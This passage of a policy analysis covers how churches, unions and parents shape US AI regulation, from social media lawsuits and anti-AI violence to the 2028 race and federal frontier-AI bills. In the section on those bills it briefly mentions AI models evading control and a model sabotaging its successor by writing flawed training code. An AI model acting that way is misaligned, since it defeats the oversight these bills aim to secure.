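A general privacy law has made even less progress, though nearly everyone in Congress says they want one. In July 2022 a House committee approved a bipartisan privacy bill 53–2. It would have overridden most state privacy laws, including California's, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, declined to bring it to the floor. Senator Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. In 2024 she negotiated a new version with the House committee's Republican chair, but objections from House leaders helped stop it too.

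The two disputes were over whether federal law should block stricter state laws and whether ordinary people could sue. Companies mostly wanted to block both stricter state laws and lawsuits by individuals, while consumer groups wanted to allow both. Meanwhile, about twenty states passed their own privacy laws.

The same questions divide Congress on AI, and the KIDS Act suggests how a Democratic House might answer them. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, agreed to support the bill after Republicans rewrote it to allow stricter state laws. "The KIDS Act is a floor, not the ceiling," he told the House. Pallone is in line to chair the committee in January, and it would handle any AI preemption bill.

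### What states could do alone

States have moved fastest on phones in schools. Florida passed the first statewide restriction in 2023, and by the autumn of 2025, 35 states had laws or rules limiting students' phone use. New Jersey and Michigan followed in early 2026, bringing the total to at least 37. Governors of both parties like these rules because they cost little and no technology company has to change its product. They also raise few of the free speech problems that come with regulating a website, since the government already runs the schools.

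In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires a website to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see this material, so the state may require proof of age even though that burdens adults somewhat. About half the states had similar laws by then.

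Teenagers have a right to see most of the speech they encounter on Instagram, so the ruling doesn't settle whether states can require age checks there. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, has sued many states over such laws. Federal judges struck down Arkansas's and Ohio's in 2025. That August, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while the case continued, though Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

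Rules on firing that churches and unions support may hold up more easily in court, because they govern how employers treat workers and restrict little speech. Laws that require companies to publish safety plans or label AI output are more open to legal challenge, because compelled statements also raise free speech questions.

### Australia's age limit

Australia went much further than any American state. In November 2024, about a week after the government introduced the bill, parliament passed a law barring children under 16 from having accounts on major platforms. Both main parties supported it, and Australia's constitution protects speech much less than the American one does. The law took effect on December 10, 2025. Companies that don't take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 off can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents aren't punished.

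In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The country has about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had more than one account, and the figure doesn't show how many stopped using social media. Some teenagers got past the checks within days, for example by using an older person's face. After less than a year, it's too early to judge the effects on mental health, which was the reason for the law. The Australian case is better evidence about politics than about the law's effects. It suggests that broad public support can become law very quickly when a government controls its parliament and courts have little reason to intervene.

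### Juries instead of senators

American parents got much of what they wanted by suing. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, so their lawyers challenged the design of the products. In a Los Angeles trial, a 20-year-old known as KGM blamed features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications for getting her addicted as a child. The judge told jurors to ignore the content she had seen.

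On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable and awarded KGM $3 million, then recommended another $3 million as punishment (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). She had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life. Two of the twelve jurors sided with the companies throughout, but the law required only nine to agree. Meta is appealing.

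The states had a bigger case. Attorneys general from states including California, Florida, Kentucky and Tennessee had investigated Meta together, and dozens of states sued in 2023. In August 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states for up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Other reports put the settlement at up to $18 billion with 48 states. Either amount is about a month of Meta's revenue.

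The product changes may matter more than the money. Meta agreed to cap the time children spend on Instagram and Facebook each day, stop notifications during school hours, check ages more reliably and limit features such as "like" counts (Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak. New Mexico had already won $375 million from a jury when a judge awarded it another $567 million and ordered Meta to limit minors' time on its platforms and restrict its AI chatbots (ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026)).

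Attorneys general have some advantages over legislators. They don't need 60 Senate votes, and a Republican from Tennessee can work with a Democrat from California without agreeing about anything else. They used existing consumer protection laws, so neither side had to worry about what a new law would say.

But settlements have limits. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, reports that Snap settled with two teenagers the week opening statements were due in their trial, after Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled. Courts had picked such cases to show what thousands of similar claims were worth, and each settlement removes one from that sample. Settlements also set no legal precedent, so the next company can make the same arguments again.

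A plaintiff in a hurry may also accept bad terms. More than 1,600 school districts have brought claims, and Breathitt County in Kentucky settled in May, just before its trial. Boninger (2026) found in *Taken for a Googley Ride* that the district's agreement with Google entrenches the company's products in its schools and releases Google from responsibility for future harms. She urges other districts to refuse such terms. Churches and unions that negotiate separately with AI companies could easily make similar mistakes, particularly if the company offers free software or training.

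Parent advocates in Connecticut, at least, were still pressing Congress to pass KOSA after the Meta settlement, according to *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (Hagen, 2026).

### From Instagram to companion chatbots

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, with bereaved parents beside them. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors, require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, and criminally penalize companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. Supporters of the Take It Down Act used a similar approach to get it passed, with named victims, organized parents and specific prohibitions.

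Chow reports that the Faith Family Technology network helped write the bill and that a separate coalition, which included the National Association of Evangelicals, urged the House to act on chatbots. Religious leaders were also close to the families. Father Baggot had counseled Megan Garcia, who became one of the best-known advocates for these rules after her son's death. Churches played a smaller public role in the fight over Instagram, so the AI campaign starts with more religious organization.

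As introduced, the GUARD Act would make companies verify the age of everyone who uses an AI chatbot, even an adult asking about taxes. The KIDS Act doesn't require this outright, but Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in Techdirt that fear of liability would push companies to do the same. Age checks could also divide the people who met in New Orleans. The American Civil Liberties Union, which had an analyst there, helped represent the adult industry against Texas in the *Paxton* case.

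Ambrose (2026) makes a broader objection in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. She thinks legislators are copying social media rules that didn't work, such as age checks and blanket bans, and she prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Her employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, usually sympathizes with the industry. The evidence from Australia is too thin to prove her wrong, but keeping children off companion chatbots is easier than keeping them off all social media, because far fewer would lose touch with their friends.

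Congress hasn't passed the GUARD Act, and the number of rival bills is growing. Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced one in June 2026. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, who has since lost his seat, introduced another in July. Technology companies are also trying to shape the state versions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that they want rules that exempt some of their key products.

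Chatbot companies may be more vulnerable than Meta in court. Section 230 protects companies from liability for what other people post, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product, so the law probably doesn't apply to them. In May 2025 a federal judge hearing Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle the following January, so an appeals court won't decide in her case whether that output is protected.

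### A clerk can't sue over a lost job

The analogy with social media fails for job losses because lawsuits, which worked best for parents, are mostly unavailable to displaced workers, apart from cases about discrimination or broken contracts. KGM's lawyers had a hard time showing that Instagram contributed to her depression, but she had a legal claim if they could. An insurance clerk whose employer replaces her with software would have no trouble proving the cause, but she would have no claim, because at-will employment lets a company dismiss her to save money.

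The other difference is how much money the companies would lose. Meta can limit children's use and keep its adult business. Employers often buy AI to do the same work with fewer people, so a rule that prevented AI from displacing workers would remove much of their reason to buy it. Companies that sell AI to employers will therefore fight such a rule much harder than a rule about children.

Apart from teachers' unions, organized labor wasn't central to the social media fight either. Teachers' unions supported phone limits because distracted students made their members' work harder. In a 2024 survey by the National Education Association, 90% of members favored banning phones during class. The American Federation of Teachers worked with parents' groups on a 2023 report about the harm social media was doing to schools. Parents and teachers wanted the same rule for different reasons, as churches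 and unions did with Sunday closing. But phone limits didn't require anyone to give up a job or a sale.

Displaced workers could still use the courts if a legislature first gave them something to sue over, such as the right to a hearing before they lose their jobs to software. State attorneys general could then enforce that right with lawsuits like those they brought against Meta, though it wouldn't stop a company from replacing a whole department.

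## How long do such backlashes last, and what do forecasters expect?

Public anger at a technology tends to fade, but laws passed in response can last for decades. The next two years matter a lot to churches and unions because voters have noticed AI and a new Congress is about to take office.

### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs described how interest in a problem rises and falls in *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 article in the magazine The Public Interest. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

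1. The problem exists and may already be serious, but only experts and interest groups notice.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people assume the country can fix the problem if it tries.
3. People learn what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the problem.
4. Interest declines as people get discouraged or bored, and another issue replaces it.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the laws and agencies created earlier keep working.

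Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through this cycle if it hurt a minority, came from arrangements that benefited many other people, and wasn't exciting in itself. Displacement meets the first two conditions fairly well but may not meet the third, because AI keeps producing dramatic news.

He expected concern about the environment to outlast most issues, partly because pollution is visible and people can blame a few companies for it. Power Line, a conservative blog, cites the theory to explain what it calls the environmental movement's "slow and agonizing death spiral." But the Clean Air Act of 1970 is still in force more than fifty years later, so a movement can keep much of what it won after the public loses interest.

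Data centers look close to the third stage. Technology stocks fell after the midterms because investors feared slower construction, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026). Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data center capacity. Voters who opposed a local project in November didn't have to consider the effect on their retirement savings.

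The federal government has mostly created and reorganized agencies at or just after the peak of public concern about their subject. If AI follows that pattern, a coalition that wants a new regulator shouldn't wait for the next presidential election.

### Reactors and modified crops

American opposition to nuclear power lasted much longer than the cycle would suggest. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered almost none for thirty years. The collapse began before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Electricity demand had slowed, and new safety rules and lawsuits had helped raise construction costs.

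In June 1976, Californians rejected a ballot measure that would have severely restricted nuclear power, by about two to one. But the legislature had just passed a milder law that barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983. The government still has no permanent site for the waste, so the ban has lasted fifty years without opponents of nuclear power having to keep winning elections.

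Accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 revived the fear, and groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists were ready to respond each time. Eventually people's desire for electricity outweighed their fear. Gallup found 54% of Americans opposed to nuclear power in 2016 and 61% in favor in 2025. Several states have repealed their bans, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, largely because data centers need so much power.

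Europeans kept genetically modified (GM) crops off most of their farms even though no GM accident had occurred. British supermarkets sold a clearly labeled GM tomato paste successfully from 1996. That same year, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating infected beef, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Modified soybeans arrived from America a few months later. The disease had nothing to do with GM food, but many people no longer believed officials who said new food was safe. By 1999, supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands.

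European Union governments approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. They then required approval before sale and labels on food with more than 0.9% modified content. Since 2015, countries have been able to ban cultivation even of approved crops, and more than half have done so on some or all of their land. Farmers in the EU grow only one GM crop commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. But the EU imports large amounts of modified soy for animal feed, and meat from animals fed on it doesn't need a label. The opposition stopped the visible uses but not the feed imports, which would have been expensive to give up. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants.

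Both laws allowed activity to go ahead only after it was approved or a problem was solved. Bernie Sanders's data center moratorium would work the same way, lasting until Congress met its conditions. The comparison is less encouraging for rules on AI at work. European shoppers could avoid modified food at little cost, but an employer that gives up AI may lose money every month, which would give it a lasting reason to fight the law.

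### What could split the coalition

Voters often adopt the views of politicians they already like. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz analyzed surveys that tracked the same people during campaigns. When an issue became prominent, voters seldom switched to the candidate who agreed with them, and more often adopted the position of the candidate they already preferred. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative version. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they thought was his.

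If the Republican Party's next nominee campaigns against AI rules, the share of Republicans who think AI is moving too fast, 54%, could shrink quickly. That would be a serious problem for religious groups trying to win them over. But Trump could also lead his voters to support AI rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that his Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

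Abortion and sexuality have strained alliances like this before. The Catholic bishops had supported universal health coverage for decades, but they opposed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 because they thought it would let federal money pay for abortions. In 2013, bishops, evangelical leaders and unions all backed an immigration bill. Senator Patrick Leahy proposed an amendment to let Americans sponsor same-sex partners, and religious groups warned that they might withdraw their support. He withdrew the amendment, and the bill passed the Senate 68–32, but the House never voted on it.

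A law on automated firing could easily avoid subjects like contraception and sexual orientation. A chatbot law might not, because someone would have to decide what a chatbot may tell a 15-year-old about them. Teachers' unions and evangelical groups would probably disagree on that.

### Violence against AI

Some opponents of AI have also turned to violence. On April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers." Four days later, a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026) reports that the suspect then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Investigators found writings in which he predicted that the race to build AI would probably end in human extinction. These were still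 allegations when the article appeared.

The Justice Department listed opposition to data centers among the motives for a foiled June plot against a White House event (Combs, 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*). In September, protesters ransacked an AI lab and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centers (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). In Europe, anarchists set fire to a data center construction site near Paris in November 2025, and another group claimed responsibility for a January attack on Berlin power cables that left 45,000 homes without electricity. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) attributes most such attacks to lone individuals and small cells that choose similar targets with limited coordination.

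Violence can badly damage a cause. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in the 1960s moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans, enough to decide the 1968 election. A lone attacker is harder to link to a movement than a crowd is. Many groups critical of AI distanced themselves from the attack on Altman's home, according to The Soufan Center (2026), which studies extremism. Bishops and union presidents can condemn violence without changing any of their demands, so attacks will hurt them mainly if the industry or the government persuades people that they share the blame.

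Veilleux-Lepage warns that treating all opposition to AI as a security threat would probably make the violence worse. People have historically turned to violence when they saw real harm and no legitimate way to get redress. With AI, it is often unclear who made a harmful decision, so people may direct their anger at visible figures such as executives and councilmen. A right to a hearing before dismissal would help a little, because workers could dispute the decision with a person.

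### Who gets blamed for a recession?

A downturn that voters blamed on limits to AI would probably deepen the unions' split over data centers before it divided unions from churches. The public could also lose interest, as it did with climate change in the recession that began in 2007. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when a state's unemployment rose, its residents searched online less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment."

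But people could blame AI. Unemployment would draw voters' attention to software that replaces workers, whereas it distracts them from rising temperatures. If AI stocks collapsed because the companies weren't earning enough, voters might blame the companies too. Senator Elizabeth Warren is already preparing that argument. Hashim and colleagues quote her warning that Anthropic's planned share sale could leave Americans "holding the bag if the AI bubble bursts."

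Layoffs would strengthen the coalition most if a well-known employer dismissed thousands of people at once and named AI as the reason. So far, the clearest losses are among young people whom companies never hired, and they have no single visible event, such as a factory closure, to point to. A major accident could also revive public interest in the issue, as Chernobyl and Fukushima did for nuclear power. Congressional hearings can do the same on a smaller scale. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a long list of investigations that Democrats have promised, on subjects from AI companies to surveillance.

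### The 2028 candidates

A presidential candidate could keep AI in the news for two years. Democrats see voters' anxiety about AI as a rallying cry, according to Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, but most of the party's likely candidates have avoided the question of whether to pause data centers. As of August 2026, only Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna had expressed support for a pause, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). In December 2025 Ocasio-Cortez's spokesperson wouldn't say whether she supported a moratorium (Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025)), but three months later she announced a bill for one.

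The likely candidates' positions differ widely:

| Potential candidate | Position on AI |
|---|---|
| JD Vance, Republican | Warns that heavy regulation would help China and protect the biggest companies from competitors |
| Ron DeSantis, Republican | Wants limits on chatbots and local power to refuse data centers |
| Josh Hawley, Republican | Would ban AI companions for minors |
| Gavin Newsom, Democrat | Signed California's laws on firing, chatbots and frontier AI; didn't answer Axios on a pause |
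| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Democrat | Sponsors the federal data center moratorium |
| Ro Khanna, Democrat | Supports a data center pause and protection for displaced workers |
| Rahm Emanuel, Democrat | Would accept a pause, but wants a plan for energy and for companies to pay for grid upgrades |
| Kamala Harris and Pete Buttigieg, Democrats | Didn't answer Axios on a pause |

Vance is the most important of these for religious conservatives. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, describes him as an accelerationist who distrusts Silicon Valley. When AI executives asked for government oversight in September, Vance suspected a "Trojan horse." He has also said that AI "will never replace human beings," which makes it hard for him to campaign on displacement. DeSantis and Hawley could use the issue against him in a primary, where evangelicals could vote for a candidate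 who is stricter on AI without leaving their party. AlterNet's *Trump’s MAGA successor 'handcuffed' by increasingly 'problematic' policy* summarizes a February Politico report that described the same weakness, and also names Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, as a Republican critic.

Unions are pushing Democrats in the same direction but want something different from Ocasio-Cortez's bill. At the AFL-CIO's June convention, Chrissy Lynch, head of its Massachusetts federation, called an executive order by Newsom "not helpful" because it offered more research instead of action (Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*). She also opposed a moratorium. Newsom issued another order in September, and *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) linked his growing interest in AI to his expected campaign. He then signed most of what California's unions had asked for. A Democrat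 who campaigned on his record could satisfy the AFL-CIO without promising to slow AI.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Hashim made the boldest prediction about federal law. The day after the midterms, he wrote that he suspected that in the first few months of 2027 Congress would pass a bill requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He reasoned that Democrats need only four Republican votes in the Senate, that defeat would make Republicans more willing to defy Trump, and that AI companies would soften their opposition. He thought Trump might then sign a bill he would have rejected a year earlier, but gave no odds.

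Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that a month later Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, each of which would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan, who is revising one of them, argues that Congress can't wait for 2028 because the next president will inherit whatever it builds (Trahan). This is good evidence that Democrats will try to pass a law, but the timetable looks too optimistic. Even the Take It Down Act, which only two House members opposed, took eleven months to become law. Irwin and colleagues also expect Democrats to fracture over AI, since the party won with many different kinds of candidate. A safety law could also pass without giving churches or unions anything they have asked for on jobs or dignity.

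electionodds.live's *AI index* tracks the odds on Kalshi, a market where people trade contracts on future events, for candidates who want to slow AI. In June 2026 it gave Ocasio-Cortez a 98% chance of winning her House race and Eric Sorensen, an Illinois Democrat, 93%. These odds aren't much use for predicting a law, because they concern elections and both candidates were incumbents in a good year for their party.

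The newsletter Transformer has published a series called *2028: The AI Election*. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, said in *Special Edition* the day after the midterms that AI would be the number-one issue of 2028, though his company benefits from being seen as that important. In the October poll, under 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as their most important issue, while 22% named the economy. The share naming AI would have to grow more than fortyfold to catch up. AI is more likely to matter in 2028 as part of an argument about jobs and prices.

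### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters who expected a violent backlash were mostly right. In August 2025, three months before the fire near Paris, The National (2025) reported Lubrano's warning that data centers could become targets. That September, *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025), by the risk intelligence company RANE, called it very likely that AI would feed extremism and spur violence in the coming years.

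They were less accurate about motives. The Soufan Center (2025) suggested in November that perceived job losses could drive violence. But the suspect in the attack on Altman's home wrote about extinction, and whoever shot at Gibson's house left a note about data centers. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described a 10,000-person protest in Washington in late 2026, amid fear for jobs. The clearest opposition that autumn instead came from small towns voting on land and electricity.

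In March 2026, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier predicted in *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* that AI would become more important in politics and that resistance to data centers might divide Trump's supporters. AI did become more important, and many Republicans voted for local restrictions, but most still voted for Republican candidates. Sanders and Schneier also thought that arguments about AI and human dignity had "limited political salience." Nothing in the November results contradicts this, though religious leaders have two years to change it before the presidential election.

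## Would the coalition help or hinder rules against catastrophic AI risk?

The coalition has probably helped so far, though its members rarely had catastrophic risk in mind. Churches and unions fought federal preemption to protect children, workers and state power, and their success left states free to pass laws on frontier AI. Trahan argues that the ten-year ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025 would have voided California's and New York's frontier laws before they took effect and prevented Illinois's law on yearly audits. All three states acted after the Senate rejected the ban.

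Congress is now writing safety rules of its own, so churches and unions will have to decide which ones they want and what they would give up to get them.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released an initial draft of the Great American AI Act. Its three-year freeze would have covered a California law that makes AI companies disclose summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) lists two provisions for workers, a study of an "adjustment assistance" program and a report on workforce policy options. Both unions and industry groups opposed the draft.

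In July the two introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, built from the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department. They left out the worker sections. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report serious safety incidents |
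| Large | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in 36 months | Publish a safety plan and follow it; pass a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in 36 months | Give a licensed private verifier access to records at any time |

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding.

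The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also have helped with a weapon, done something like a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Replacing ten thousand clerks at an insurer wouldn't meet this definition, and neither would a series of separate suicides to which a chatbot contributed. Unions and family groups would therefore have to support the bill for reasons other than their usual ones.

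Sources disagree on whether the bill's preemption clause would override existing state laws. The clause refers to new state duties, but Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, which already exist, as its targets. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, an article from Policy Gradients, a think tank that likes the bill, describes the clause as overriding new state laws. An online essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, says it would displace the three existing laws, and calls that "a bold bet" because courts might strike down the federal version.

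Most safety groups still liked the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The collection doesn't quote a union or a religious body, and her office would presumably have included one if it could. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which helped organize the faith leaders' letters, was less enthusiastic. It objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

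### The bills that followed

On November 19, two weeks after the midterms, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The bill would give outside evaluators embedded access to the largest labs and require developers to report near misses. The government could order specific corrections or pause a model when a developer did not adequately reduce a catastrophic risk. Trahan says the revision also responds to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research needed to build better AI.

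On the same day, three other representatives outlined a competing bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls it "a floor – not a ceiling." Senator Adam Schiff has introduced a third bill, the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act is the strongest, partly because it would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, but they note that most of its rules wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

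Then, on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) counts five branches of regulation in the outline, some of which Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. The details in the table come from AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026).

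| Proposal | Who checks the models | Power to stop a model | State laws it would override |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Private verifiers | Yes, if the risk is imminent | Rules on frontier risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers inside the labs | Yes, also if a developer doesn't reduce the risk | None that are stronger |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the labs | Yes | None that are stronger |
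| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Yes, since each release needs approval | None that are stronger |
| Amodei's outline | Independent auditors and embedded evaluators | Yes, for training or release | Depends on who writes the bill |

Amodei's most unusual idea is that a lab should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Evaluators could use the time to look for hidden faults before the model could pass them on, for example by writing flawed training code for its successor. In a June 2025 New York Times essay, Amodei argued that a ten-year ban on state AI laws was too blunt, but that a federal transparency standard could replace state rules. Safety groups would want to know whether he still holds that view.

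### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. He had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. The usual worry is that large companies will support rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't fit this description well, because its expensive duties would apply only to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI. Amodei's waiting period fits even less, because it would slow Anthropic as much as its American rivals and wouldn't slow a Chinese lab at all. A company seeking protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for that.

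Sacks's worry is more reasonable when applied to the verifiers, because a firm that earns most of its income from three or four labs has a reason not to upset them. The bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry, so its sponsors seem to share this concern. The SAFE AI Act largely avoids the problem by using government evaluators.

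The best evidence of capture would be the labs' support for preemption, because a company trying to protect itself would want weak federal rules that replaced strong state ones. So one test of the labs' sincerity is whether they will support a bill that lets the stronger state laws stand. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on December 2 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day, but they give up little by calling for limits in general.

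Churches and unions could help pass rules against catastrophic AI risk, since they don't sell AI models. Lawmakers and White House officials increasingly see AI executives as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). A Republican senator might find it much less awkward to vote for a bill at the bishops' request than at the request of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei.

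### What churches and unions could add

Safety bills mainly need Republican votes, and until now sponsors have tried to win them by offering to preempt state laws. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors of the July bill, three from each party. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* lists preventing "a patchwork of state regulations" among the bill's aims. When Trahan revised the bill so that it would no longer override stronger state laws, Obernolte didn't formally join the new version, though she says they are still talking.

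The coalition would help safety policy most if it could win those votes without preemption. One modest sign that this is possible is that Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, is a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act and says she likes that it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Religious conservatives made the same argument in their letters against preemption. But Maloy is one House member, and a bill needs votes from at least four Republican senators.

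Trump could also veto whatever passed. Londono (2026) concludes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Congress should write light rules that the president would accept. He works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would prefer light rules anyway, but he is right that the veto limits what Democrats can do alone. Evangelical leaders are among the few people outside the administration who could make a veto uncomfortable for Trump, if they cared enough about the bill.

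So far, unions and churches have acted mostly on AI issues other than catastrophic risk. In September, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations sent Senate leaders a list of minimum requirements for a federal law: binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent testing, and freedom for states to go further. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the conservative Institute for Family Studies both signed. No union or church did, although unions had spent more than a year demanding that states be free to go further. The SAFE AI Act would meet ARI's requirements, but Trahan's revision would not, since Hashim and colleagues report that it has no binding federal safety standards.

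Whistleblower protection may be the easiest demand to share. The June draft protected employees across the industry, but the July bill dropped those sections. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes this change because an engineer could still report a danger to the government but might lose her job for it. Unions know a lot about stopping employers from punishing people who speak up, and safety groups need employees to speak up because many risks appear inside labs before outsiders can see them.

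Limits on superintelligence also have support well outside the safety groups. In October 2025 FLI published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it could be built safely and with public support. Its signers included Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. The Pro-Human AI Declaration later called for a similar ban.

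None of the federal bills goes that far. The July FRONTIER Act would accept a model if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, a much easier test to pass. A company could argue that a cure for cancer justifies a small chance of disaster. Many safety researchers also weigh benefits against risk, but they would set the acceptable chance of disaster far lower than a company might. A Catholic critic could object to the method itself, because it lets the company weigh other people's lives against benefits it expects to sell.

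### What they could cost

A broad coalition could draw attention away from catastrophic risk, because Congress has limited time and voters who worry about AI talk mostly about jobs and electricity bills. It is mildly reassuring that Trahan puts the law on catastrophic risk first, even though she writes that people want to know whether their jobs will exist in five years. Unions may be less happy with that order.

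The administration has also made an offer that could satisfy much of the coalition without making AI safer. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a White House framework under which states could still enforce their general laws to protect children and consumers, and decide where data centers go, but couldn't regulate AI development. Parents and people fighting a local data center would keep most of what they wanted, while the frontier laws would be preempted. A coalition driven mainly by data center fights might well accept this.

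Safety policy could also become a partisan cause, as climate policy did despite having both religious and labor allies. In 2006, 86 evangelical leaders called for federal limits on carbon emissions, and the steelworkers' union and the Sierra Club founded an alliance for green jobs. In 2009, the House voted 219 to 212 to cap emissions, with only eight Republicans in favor, and the Senate never voted on the bill. Union support hadn't won over many Republicans, and most evangelicals had kept voting Republican.

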